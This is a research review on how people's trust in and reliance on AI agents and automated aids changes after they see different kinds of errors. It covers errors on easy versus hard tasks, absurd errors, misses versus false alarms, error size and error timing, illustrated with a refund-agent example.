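Not using the agent at all is always an equilibrium, because the manager never sees the evidence that would correct a low opinion of it. Using it for everything is an equilibrium if its success rates on easy and hard refunds are good enough combined. A large advantage on hard refunds can then hide a disadvantage on easy ones. When Dreyfuss and Raux let the technology improve over time, the manager starts using the agent too late and then gives it too much work.

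The proof assumes full projection and a manager who never questions her model. If the agent gets two-thirds of both easy and hard refunds right, no level of ability in her model fits the results, because the agent should do better on easy refunds. A real manager might notice the mismatch.

### Learning from sixty problems

In the delegation experiment, participants saw 30 easy and 30 hard maths problems, mixed together, with a coloured border marking the type. For each problem, they chose a random person or an AI to solve it and then saw whether their choice had succeeded, so they could learn how well each did on each type. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants then decided who would solve ten more problems of each type. The best choice was people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones.

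Half the participants met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others met a "black box", described in the instructions without any human reference. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the human-like version to encourage projection. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. A smaller share of the Morgan group made the best choice (55%, compared with 73%).

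These percentages come from a second sample of only 117 people. In the first sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux labelled the types of problem "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample because they think many participants in the first had misjudged which type was harder for people. The finding about over-delegation is therefore better supported than the finding about good choices.

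Even with Morgan, more than half the participants settled on the partial delegation that the theorem rules out under full projection, so most of them can't have been projecting fully by the end. Their average beliefs also suggest this. After the sixty problems, people in the human-like condition put the AI's success rate at 71% on easy problems and 70% on hard ones, so on average they had learned that difficulty made no difference to it. They put people's success rate on easy problems at 72%, about the same as the AI's. Some of those who gave Morgan everything may therefore have misjudged how good it was rather than which problems suited it. Giving the AI everything also lowered the score only slightly, to an average of 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice.

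### Absurd answers to parents

The field experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux varied how unreasonable the wrong answer was, rather than how easy the failed task was, as in the maths experiments. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey compares a parent's question with a library of prepared questions and displays the answer to the closest match. The site's team has checked every answer, so Dewey's typical error is to give a sound answer to a different question.

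In Dewey's records, one parent asked for the best car seat to buy and got advice on choosing a brand of baby food. Another asked almost the same thing and was told where in the car to install the seat. Neither answer was useful, but a person might conceivably make the second mistake. The researchers found five such pairs, each with two useless answers to much the same question. One group of parents rated how useful the answers were, and another estimated the chance that a reasonable person would misunderstand the question in that way.

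In the main experiment, 905 current or prospective parents each saw three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones. About half saw useless answers from the more reasonable side of the pairs, and the rest saw useless answers from the less reasonable side. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more in the group that saw the less reasonable errors, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Among those who had seen the more reasonable errors, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen the less reasonable ones.

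Actual use differed in the same direction, at 3.3% and 1.3%, but those rates represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in link choices is stronger evidence.

The pairs weren't perfectly matched, since the more reasonable answer had a slightly higher average usefulness rating in all five. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for usefulness in their analysis, but a small difference would be hard to detect with about 26 raters per conversation. The "reasonable" errors were also not very reasonable. Raters typically put the chance that a sensible person would make them at 13% to 25%, compared with 12% or less for the others. Comparing absurd errors with ordinary human ones might have produced a larger effect.

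Dreyfuss and Raux point out that parents rated most of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so an absurd error was a poor guide to its overall quality. People who gave up on Dewey were therefore missing a good service, but they didn't necessarily reason badly from the two failures in five answers they had seen.

### Whether human difficulty predicts AI failures now

A system has a jagged profile when its strengths and weaknesses don't follow what people find easy or hard. GPT-3.5's maths results were jagged, but people judging today's agents need to know whether those agents' results are jagged too.

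*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) applied item response theory to language models' results to estimate how hard questions were for them, then compared these estimates with human-based measures of difficulty. The estimates had little or no positive correlation with the human-based measures on most datasets. The correlation was weakly positive on ARC, a set of school science questions, and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of academic questions.

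Results can also differ within a single test. In *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic language skills, the models' median accuracy was 58% on questions human annotators labelled easy, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. On syntax questions, however, accuracy fell steadily as the labelled difficulty rose.

Based on research on models that mark short school answers, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) warns against judging how hard a task is for AI by how hard it is for people. How closely human markers agreed on a question didn't reliably predict how well the models marked it. This is weaker evidence about difficulty in general, because the estimate had wide uncertainty and markers can disagree when the marking scheme is vague.

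Dutch word puzzles provide some contrary evidence. *The Shared Word* (2026) groups puzzles by how many of three human judgements were correct, and finds that models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, for example, solved 18% of the puzzles where all three judgements were wrong and 47% of those where all three were correct. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong, so it is not unusual for it to solve a puzzle that people find hard.

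Human difficulty thus predicts AI failures in some domains but not others, so the results of the maths experiments can't be generalised to all of them. Most of this evidence also concerns single questions, whereas an agent has to complete a series of steps. The evidence on longer tasks is mixed too. The time a job takes people seems to predict agents' failures in coding, but it didn't for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

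The shop's manager can test this on her own agent by asking the clerks to rate a few hundred refunds for difficulty before they see the agent's decisions, then comparing its failure rates on the easy and hard ones. If the rates are similar, a failure on an easy refund should change her estimate of how often the agent will be right about as much as a failure on a hard one.

### The case for taking foolish errors seriously

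Dreyfuss and Raux don't call human projection a bias. They argue that a typical user knows so little about how an AI works that relying on how people would perform could be entirely rational. The alternative is to learn the agent's success rate separately for each kind of task, which avoids false assumptions but takes much longer. If the manager wanted to show 99% reliability on each of twenty kinds of refund, she would need 299 error-free runs of each, or nearly 6,000 in total. Someone who has seen five answers from a chatbot has far too little data to do this.

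Someone who is unsure whether human difficulty applies to the agent should still treat a failure on an easy task as somewhat worse. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that the agent fails at the rates in the first table or at rates unrelated to human difficulty (21% if it is able and 60% if it is weak). She should then put the probability that the agent is able at 29% after one failure on a hard refund and 20% after one on an easy refund. This gap is much smaller than the one between 31% and 6%.

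An unreasonable error may also reveal that the agent lacks some understanding that many other tasks require. If the refund agent misreads the date 03/04, it has chosen one of two sensible readings, and the manager can ask customers to write out the month. But if it refunds more than the customer paid for the whole order, it may not understand that a refund returns money the customer has paid. The manager would then have reason to doubt how it handles every refund with unusual numbers, including those it has got right so far.

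However, a foolish mistake can have a narrow cause. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", although it had passed a Wharton business school course. Language models process text in chunks that are often longer than a letter, so difficulty with spelling is weak evidence about their business knowledge. An observer who doesn't know the cause can't tell whether the mistake reflects a narrow problem or a broader one, so it may be prudent to assume the broader one until someone investigates.

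Errors on easy tasks can also make failures harder to predict, which costs money even if the agent's success rate is unchanged. If most of an agent's errors are on gift-card refunds, clerks can review only those refunds, but if the same number of errors are spread across all refunds, they have to review every one. Some easy-task errors are still predictable. If an agent always misreads dates in a particular format, the manager can route those requests to a clerk once she has found the pattern.

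The manager also has reason to be cautious because she no longer knows how bad an error can be. She has a fair idea of the worst error a tired clerk will make, and it is less serious than paying $4,000 for a $40 kettle. After seeing the agent do that, she may reasonably raise her estimate of the average loss per error, and therefore the success rate she requires for live mode. She might then take the agent out of live mode even though she thinks it is right as often as before. A hard limit on payments would remove much of this worry, and it costs less than giving up the agent.

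These last two arguments can justify using an agent less or checking it more, but not a lower estimate of how often it is right. In the parenting experiment, people who saw an absurd first failure estimated the chatbot's accuracy to be about 14 percentage points lower than people who saw a more reasonable one, so concern about harm or supervision can't fully explain that result.

### Telling projection from prudence

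People's reactions to an AI's successes are one way to tell projection from caution. Success on a hard problem signals high ability, so it gives people who project a reason to become more confident in the AI. People who are only worried about harm or unpredictability have no particular reason to. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, difficulty mattered more after successes than after failures, which fits projection better than caution. Caution also doesn't explain why some participants gave Morgan all the problems.

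Another test would change the stakes while keeping the error the same. Researchers could show two groups the same foolish refund, then tell only one group that the agent can pay out at most $20 and that a clerk can reverse every payment. If people react out of concern for harm, the group told about these limits should regain most of its willingness to use the agent. If projection explains the reaction, estimates of the agent's success rate should stay low in both groups. Researchers would need to ask about willingness and success rate separately, since a single question about trust would combine them.

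Experimenters could also vary whether a task's difficulty for humans predicts the agent's failures. One group would learn from an agent that fails mostly on hard tasks, and another from an agent that fails equally often on all tasks. As the evidence builds up, prudent people should come to treat failures on easy tasks differently in the two groups, whereas people who project would keep treating them alike. The delegation experiment included only the second kind of agent, and average beliefs about it did adjust. Projection may therefore be mostly a starting assumption, which matters a great deal to someone who tries a chatbot five times and much less to someone who works with one every day.

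None of these experiments would show whether the inference is accurate. To find out, researchers would have to compare many agents doing the same job and check whether those that make more absurd errors also fail more often on everything else. Dewey's good overall record isn't enough to tell, because Dewey is only one chatbot. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food may well have a worse method of matching questions than one that confuses buying a car seat with installing it. If that were true of most parenting chatbots, the parents who chose the articles would have been following a sensible rule that happened to fail for Dewey.

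## Experiments on obvious mistakes and later reliance

The parents who saw absurd answers from Dewey lost more confidence in it and were less likely to choose it afterwards. Other experimenters have tested whether people rely less on an automated aid, a forecasting model or an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes, and their results conflict.

### Missing easy targets

In 2006, the psychologists Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson asked people to detect targets with help from an automated aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. In the second, the aid made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones. It made little difference whether these errors were misses or false alarms.

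In both experiments, participants whose aid erred on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials than participants whose aid erred only on difficult ones. This was a particularly poor judgement in the first experiment, because the aid that missed easy targets didn't miss difficult ones, so participants overruled it on the trials where it was most useful.

They also did worse overall, because the easy errors lowered their decision criterion, which is how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. Someone with a lower criterion reports more targets on weak evidence, including some that aren't there.

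Human projection could explain this result, but so could how easily people notice the errors. Someone who plainly sees a target knows that the aid has missed it, but on a difficult trial they may not know whether they or the aid is right. Two aids that make the same number of errors can therefore seem to have very different error rates, even to someone who makes no assumptions about what machines find hard.

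### Watching an algorithm err

People may also judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested this in five experiments with 2,367 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 361 people predicted how well business students had done on their course, using details from the students' applications such as test scores and interview ratings. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results. Others made 15 forecasts themselves and saw how they had done, others did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own in ten more rounds, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

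Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was the better choice in every group. Seeing their own results didn't make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts. A fourth experiment found the same drop in choosing the model when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

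The model had a much larger advantage in another pair of experiments, in which 410 and then 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Human forecasts had nearly twice the model's average error, but participants who had seen the model perform still chose it less often. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better. When Dietvorst and colleagues looked only at these people, the drop in choosing the model was still significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison, but not in the smaller airline experiment (p = 0.11).

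The size of the drop also varied. In the larger airline experiment, some people expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen its results chose it, and 55% of those who had seen its results, including its mistakes, still did.

Participants in that experiment also estimated how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right, and how many they would:

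| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither set of results | 30.4 | 16.7 |
| Their own results | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| The model's results | 15.2 | 9.1 |
| Both | 15.8 | 8.6 |
| Actual average | 6.0 | 2.2 |

People initially expected the model to make five times as many perfect predictions as it did, so losing confidence in it made their expectations more accurate. If anything, they were still too optimistic after seeing it perform. Their estimate for themselves also fell by half after they saw their own results, so on this measure, at least, they didn't learn much more from the model's errors than from their own.

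People who had seen both sets of results expected the model to get about twice as many states right as they would, but many still made the mistake of betting on themselves. Across the five experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. A better estimate of an agent's success rate may therefore not be enough to correct someone's reliance on it. In the shop, the manager could correctly learn that her agent makes more errors than she thought, and then move the work to clerks who make even more.

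Participants may have chosen the human partly because they thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Neither ability could have helped here, because participants either got no feedback during the paid rounds or made only one paid forecast. A later experiment on taking advice fits this explanation. People relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know, but differently on ones they had seen make mistakes, and evidence that an adviser could learn offset that effect.

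The experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues don't show how people react to obvious mistakes, because the model's errors were ordinary misses in a difficult forecasting task. Participants rated the model as better than people at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake might surprise them more.

The experiments also do not show that people generally dislike algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) argue in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. They criticise other researchers for citing studies of how people react to seeing an algorithm err as if those studies measured how often people use algorithms in general.

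### Bad advice from a computer and from a person

*Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) compared people's reactions to bad advice from a machine and from a human. According to Quartz, which reported on the experiment before the paper was published, 160 students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms, an unfamiliar task. They received advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a specialist in managing operating rooms. Halfway through the 14 trials, the adviser gave them bad advice.

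The students reported equal trust in the two advisers at the start. After the bad advice, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by only about 5%. Quartz describes these figures as how often students relied on the adviser. But *Mortal Versus Machine* (Prahl, 2018), a dissertation that includes the experiment, measures the use of advice by how far people move from their first estimate towards the adviser's. The 70% may therefore mean that students moved 70% of the way on average.

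Prahl and Van Swol found no general preference for human advice, so the difference appeared only after the error. The students also said they had much more in common with the human adviser, although they had no relationship with either. Prahl later found that people reacted more strongly when an automated adviser had replaced a human one. This is a concern for the shop's manager, whose agent is taking over work that her clerks used to do.

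In each of three later experiments, an obvious mistake lowered people's ratings of an adviser's reliability, but by no more for machines than for a human. Participants assessed loan applications, X-ray images or a simulated chemical plant, with recommendations from a supposed AI, a conventional decision-support program or a human expert. Half of them received one obviously wrong recommendation. People trusted the human more whether or not there had been an error. In the X-ray task, the average trust rating was 83 for the human and 66 for the AI.

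The researchers think this might be because they described the human as an expert, whereas earlier experiments often used a novice. That can't fully explain the conflict, since the human adviser in the hospital experiment was also a specialist. The type of task may matter too. The evidence that people react more harshly to machines is mixed, and Prahl and Van Swol tested only one task, with students.

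Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a different asymmetry when people supervised a system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The aid's failures affected people's trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. This is often reasonable. Suppose the manager thinks it equally likely that her agent is right 95% of the time or 80% of the time. One correct refund should raise her belief in the better agent from 50% to only 54%, because both kinds of agent usually get refunds right. One wrong refund should lower it from 50% to 20%. So a sharp drop in trust after one error doesn't show that someone overreacted unless the experimenter also knows what they believed beforehand.

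### Bidding to use a diagram tool

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to put people off a generative AI tool more than errors on hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux had found this pattern in people's estimates of ChatGPT's accuracy. Papenmeier and colleagues (2022) had also found that people thought a predictive model less accurate when it failed on tasks described as "easy" than on tasks described as "difficult" or "impossible". Those studies measured people's beliefs, and Anthis and colleagues wanted to know whether people would also pay less to use the tool.

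The researchers recruited 577 American adults and showed each of them ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The simplest diagram had three boxes in a row, and the most complex had seven boxes with a fork or another complication. For each attempt, participants saw a sketch of the intended diagram and the written request, and earned $0.10 if they correctly predicted whether the tool would succeed. They then saw the result. The researchers had arranged for the tool to fail on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. It failed on the simplest diagrams for half of the participants and on the most complex for the rest.

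Participants then saw a summary of the tool's performance and moved on to eight new diagrams. For each one, they bid for the chance to write a request themselves and earn $0.50 if the tool drew the diagram correctly. The computer picked a price at random. Participants who had bid at least that much paid the random price, not their bid, and used the tool. The others paid nothing and didn't use it.

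This procedure gives people a reason to bid what the chance is worth to them. If they bid less, they may miss a price they would gladly have paid, and if they bid more, they may have to pay too much. Someone who only cares about average earnings and thinks the tool will succeed with probability p should bid p × $0.50. Working backwards from the average bids gives the success rate that would justify them:

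| Errors seen in ten | Success rate seen | Average bid | Success rate that justifies the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

Participants who saw more errors bid less, as the researchers had predicted. The success rate that participants saw fell by 40 percentage points, but the rate implied by their bids fell by only 12. People who saw a single error also bid far less than a 90% success rate would justify. They may have disliked the gamble or the effort, or doubted that they could write a good request. Because bids responded weakly even to the number of errors, they were unlikely to respond strongly to which diagrams the tool got wrong.

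Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid $0.23 on average, and those who saw errors on hard diagrams bid $0.25. The difference was about a cent before rounding and wasn't statistically significant (standard error of about a cent, p = 0.16). The researchers also expected difficulty to matter more when there were several errors, but found no sign of this.

People's stated expectations did respond to difficulty. Before and after the task, participants rated four statements about how useful AI is to them, such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Their ratings fell by 0.09 points more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036). This is rather weak evidence, because the test was one-sided, meaning it could only detect an effect in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. The statements are also about AI in general, so participants could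 have lowered their ratings slightly without changing their minds about this tool.

Anthis and colleagues also tested whether errors on easy diagrams reduce use at least as much as errors on hard diagrams when people see two more of the hard errors. They counted this as supported if people who saw the easy errors bid less than 5 cents more than people who saw the hard ones. The comparison of three easy errors with five hard ones met this standard, and the comparison of one with three narrowly missed it. But two extra errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents overall, so the first comparison could easily have met the standard even if difficulty had no effect.

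### Why difficulty hardly affected the bids

The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference. Anthis and colleagues chose the sample size to give more than an 80% chance of detecting a 5-cent difference, which is almost as large as the effect of going from one error to five. With a standard error of 1 cent, the main comparison would have had about a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 cents, but only about a 25% chance of detecting 1 cent. The result makes a large effect unlikely, but failing on easy diagrams could still be as off-putting as one or two more errors.

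The easy and hard diagrams may also have been too similar. A person can draw a seven-box diagram with a fork in a few minutes, so failing on it isn't much more excusable than failing on one with three boxes. The difference in difficulty also shrinks as errors are added. A participant who saw one error saw it on either the easiest or the hardest of the ten diagrams, but with five errors, both the "easy" and the "hard" failures extended to the middle of the difficulty ranking. The difference in bids was about 2 cents with one error and 1 cent with several, which fits this explanation but is well within the noise.

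People may also act on their beliefs less fully than they report them. That would fit the larger response in stated expectations, but the difference between the two results is too small to show it. Paid choices can respond to errors, as they did in the forecasting experiments. The form of the choice probably matters. Participants in those experiments had to pick either the model or a human, so a small loss of confidence could reverse the choice of anyone who was nearly undecided. In the diagram experiment, the same loss of confidence would take only a cent or two off a bid. A manager who has to choose between live mode and draft mode may therefore switch after a mistake that hardly changes her estimate of the agent.

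Averaging the bids is another possible reason, and perhaps the most important. Of the eight diagrams that people bid on, two were easier, four were of medium difficulty and two were harder. Someone who concluded that the tool was bad at simple diagrams and good at complex ones might bid 10 cents less on each of the two easier diagrams and 10 cents more on each of the two harder ones. Their average bid would stay the same, even though they had reacted strongly and sensibly.

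Madhavan and colleagues avoided this problem by looking at trust on difficult trials, and Dreyfuss and Raux by always asking people to predict performance on a hard problem. The closest comparison in Anthis and colleagues' data would be bids on the two hardest diagrams alone. If human projection were at work, people who had seen easy errors would bid less on those too. The data are published, so other researchers could check this without a new experiment.

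### Expected patterns and clear patterns

Anthis and colleagues suggest that people's reactions to a jagged profile depend on what they call alignment and clarity. Alignment is how well the tool's strengths and weaknesses fit what the user expected. Clarity is how certain the user is about what the tool can and can't do.

An error pattern can be clear without being aligned with what people expect. If the refund agent fails on every order that contains exactly one item and succeeds on all the others, nobody would have expected it, but the clerks will soon notice the pattern and handle those orders themselves. If the agent fails on complicated gift-card refunds instead, the pattern is aligned with their expectations, so they will need fewer examples to learn what it can do. If its errors are random, the pattern is unclear even if the clerks know the error rate well.

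In the diagram experiment, the errors on easy diagrams were unexpected but about as clear as the errors on hard ones. The diagrams appeared roughly from easiest to hardest or the reverse, so the failures were grouped at the beginning or the end. The researchers chose this order to make the pattern easier to spot. If errors on easy diagrams normally put people off by making the tool harder to predict, this order would have removed much of the reason to be put off.

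The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after a result they hadn't predicted, and their experiment didn't vary how clear the error pattern was. They suggest a follow-up in which the errors depend on something less noticeable, such as unusual characters in the labels, or occur at random. They expect an unclear pattern to reduce reliance more than an unexpected one. If they are right, telling people exactly where a tool fails should restore much of their willingness to use it, even if the failures are foolish.

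### How the results fit together

Clarity might also explain part of the target-detection result, because people who see an aid miss an obvious target may not be able to tell where else it will fail. But the two experiments differ in how people learned about the errors. In the diagram experiment, participants saw each failure and then a summary with the error rate, so an error on a hard diagram was as visible as one on an easy diagram. People who have to find the errors themselves are probably more likely to notice those on easy items. Experimenters could separate these explanations by repeating the target-detection task and telling half the participants after every trial whether the aid was right. If the result depends on which errors people notice, errors on easy items should reduce reliance no more than errors on hard ones in that half.

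The parenting experiment is harder to compare with the others because it varied how absurd the answers were. A wrong diagram of three boxes is an error on an easy task, but it may look like an ordinary slip, so the lack of a clear effect in the diagram experiment is only weak evidence about unreasonable errors.

People's experience with AI might also matter. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how often they read or watch material about AI. Among those who answered "rarely" or "never" and had seen five errors, bids were much lower when the errors were on easy diagrams. More frequent readers and viewers showed no such difference. This fits Dreyfuss and Raux's prediction that people project more when they know less about an AI. Frequent readers may already have heard that AI can fail at simple things.

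However, this analysis was exploratory and made dozens of comparisons, though the researchers corrected for their number. The standard errors of 1 or 2 cents also look too small, perhaps because the analysis treated each person's eight bids as if they came from eight different people. Each of the six experimental groups had only about 96 people. Given the spread of bids implied by the power calculation, comparing two halves of a group would give a standard error of more than 3 cents. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with many more people who know little about AI before anyone could rely on this result.

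## Other features of errors: size, timing, direction and breach of instructions

Besides how easy the failed task was, people may react to whether the agent missed a problem or raised a false alarm, how large the error was, when it happened and what kind of mistake it was. An agent can also break a rule while getting the right result, which is a different worry from a lack of skill.

### Misses and false alarms

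Suppose the refund agent also screens requests for fraud. It gives each request a suspicion score and alerts a clerk when the score passes a cutoff. In signal detection theory, an alert is a hit if the request is fraudulent and a false alarm if it is honest. If the agent sends no alert, the result is a miss for a fraudulent request and a correct rejection for an honest one. Sensitivity is how well the scores separate fraudulent requests from honest ones, while the cutoff determines whether the agent makes more misses or more false alarms.

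If 40 of the shop's 2,000 weekly requests are fraudulent, and the scores follow two bell curves of equal width with centres two standard deviations apart, two possible cutoffs give these results:

| Cutoff | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 34 | 6 | 311 | 10% | 99.6% |
| High | 20 | 20 | 45 | 31% | 99.0% |

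The agent is equally sensitive in both rows.

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two responses to a system that raises alerts. Compliance is acting on an alert, and "reliance" is taking no action while the system is silent. "Confidence in silence" is a clearer name for the second, because "reliance" can also mean accepting an agent's work in general. In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and confidence in silence only on how often silences are right. A clerk looking at a fraud alert gains nothing from knowing that the agent also misses some frauds. False alarms should therefore make clerks slower to act on alerts, and misses should make them check requests that the agent didn't flag.

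Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students and published the experiment as a journal article in 2007. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge for failures, which took some mental arithmetic. One group had no aid, one had a perfect aid, and two had aids that were right on 48 of 80 trials. One of these imperfect aids gave 32 false alarms but missed no failures, while the other missed 32 of the 40 failures but gave no false alarms. The researchers told participants which kind of error to expect.

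| Aid | Time to report a failure after a true alarm | Sensitivity in detecting failures (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0.37 s | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 1.69 s | 2.04 |

Misses didn't affect compliance, as the theory predicts. But false alarms reduced both compliance and users' confidence in the aid's silence. While the aid that gave false alarms was silent, its users steered worse than people with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, even though this aid's silence always meant that nothing was wrong. Users of the aid that gave false alarms also detected failures less accurately than people with no aid.

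Participants agreed with 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they weren't simply ignoring them, and much of the harm seems to have been time spent double-checking. Each group had only about eight people, and few real products make frequent errors in one direction and none in the other.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may do more damage because they are easier to notice. A voice announcing a failure that hasn't happened is obviously wrong, whereas a miss may go unnoticed until the end of the trial. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, made the two kinds of error equally visible. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat", and learned after every image whether they had been right. Participants whose red cues were right 95% of the time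 used the green cues. Those whose red cues were right only 75% of the time didn't measurably use the green cues, although these were right 90% of the time in both groups. Changing the accuracy of the green cues didn't affect how people responded to the red ones.

So visibility, at least in this simple sense, can't explain the asymmetry. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any sign of unreliability makes them unwilling to assume that all is well.

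Rice (2009) found that false alarms and misses each lowered both compliance with alerts and reliance on silence, though false alarms had their larger effect on compliance and misses on reliance. Gérard and Manzey (2010), cited by Wiczorek and colleagues, found that a few misses sharply lowered confidence in silence, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the accuracy of alerts. The evidence therefore supports the direct effects of each error type fairly well, but not the claim that false alarms are generally worse than misses.

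Passing a case to a clerk is also a kind of alert. If the refund agent passes on too many simple refunds, the clerks may slow down on those and start rechecking refunds the agent settled alone. This extrapolates from studies that used gauges and blurred digits, but the manager could easily check it by timing the clerks.

### Near-perfect answers and large errors

When an agent estimates an amount, its errors also differ in size. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*) found that people have diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error. Going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 1 bothers them more than going from off by 10 to off by 11.

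If someone's dissatisfaction grows more slowly as errors get larger, they can prefer a method with a worse average error. Suppose a shop needs to estimate what repairs will cost. One method is always $4 off. The other is exactly right half the time and $10 off the other half, so its average error is $5. If dissatisfaction equals the square root of the error, it is √4 = 2 for the steady method and averages ½ × √10, or about 1.6, for the uneven one, so the uneven method is more satisfying. Many statistical models instead minimise the squared error, which is 16 for the steady method and averages 50 for the uneven one.

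Dietvorst and Bharti found that people choose between methods by how likely they think each is to give a near-perfect answer, and that they prefer more variable performance when all else is equal. This can put people off algorithms in unpredictable domains, such as forecasting next year's share prices, where even the best possible algorithm will rarely be almost exactly right. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, people will put up with more very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones, and may not dislike algorithms as such.

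*Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025), a follow-up with 16 studies, found that people also tend to make their own predictions this way, naming the most likely outcome instead of the average one even if this makes their expected error larger. The preference influenced choices when money was at stake too. Dietvorst offers several possible reasons, such as that people remember forecasts only as right, almost right or wrong, or that they are used to contests in which only the winner gets anything. He doesn't try to establish which of these explains the preference.

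The preference can't fully explain algorithm aversion. In the airline experiments, many people bet on themselves even though they expected the model to rank more states exactly right.

It can be reasonable to prefer an agent that makes occasional large errors to one that makes constant small ones. If every wrong refund leads to a complaint that costs a shop $30 to handle, an agent that is exactly right half the time and $10 off the other half costs the shop an average of $20 per refund, while one that is always $4 off costs $34. If nobody complains, the averages are $5 and $4, so the second agent is cheaper.

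Diminishing sensitivity also implies that the frequency of errors should matter more than their size. Under the square-root rule, ten errors of $10 cause about three times as much dissatisfaction as a single error of $100. But this applies to errors on one numerical scale. A $4,000 refund on a kettle may still matter much more than a $400 one, because a very large error also makes the manager wonder how bad the next one could be.

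### Early and late errors

If an agent's success rate is constant, the order of its results carries no information about its reliability. If it succeeds with probability p, the chance of 13 successes and one failure in a given order is p¹³(1 − p), whether the failure comes first or last. A late error deserves more weight than an early one only if the agent may have changed, for example because the vendor recently updated the model.

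In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested whether the timing of an error affects people's trust in an AI. They asked 364 participants to imagine being military operators or social media moderators, and showed them 14 images that an AI had classified. Some participants saw no errors. The others saw one error, in which the AI had flagged a harmless image as dangerous. The error was either mild or severe, and it came first, last or at a random point. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

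Average trust was only slightly higher when the error came first (3.11) than when it came last (3.01). It was lowest after a severe final error (2.72), compared with 3.35 after a mild final one. Freel and colleagues conclude that severe errors late in an interaction damage trust the most, especially when the stakes are high.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. Each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. The only significant differences between individual conditions were in the military setting, between a severe final error and either a mild error or no error. None was between a severe final error and a severe first one. When the researchers left out the participants who saw no errors, the effect of timing was only just significant (p = 0.047), and the combined effect of timing and severity was no longer significant (p = 0.08).

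Studies of robots also disagree about timing. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which failures at the end of a task lowered trust more than earlier ones, and another, by Rossi and colleagues, in which severe errors at the beginning lowered it more. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people rated a bathing robot three times. Their ratings of its reliability and technical competence fell when it began making mistakes, then almost returned to the starting level even though the mistakes continued. The researchers couldn't identify the cause, but suggest that people may have considered the errors minor. People may also have got used to them.

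Some of the disagreement may come from when researchers ask people to rate the agent. People who see a late error rate the agent right after it fails, whereas those who see an early error watch many successes before rating it. Asking for a rating after every decision would show whether a late error does lasting damage or only looks worse because it is recent. Until someone settles this, there is little basis for a general rule about early and late errors. Freel and colleagues warn that a vendor could still exploit the effect by ending a demonstration on a success, so the manager should judge the agent by its error count.

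### Wrong facts, bias and invented sources

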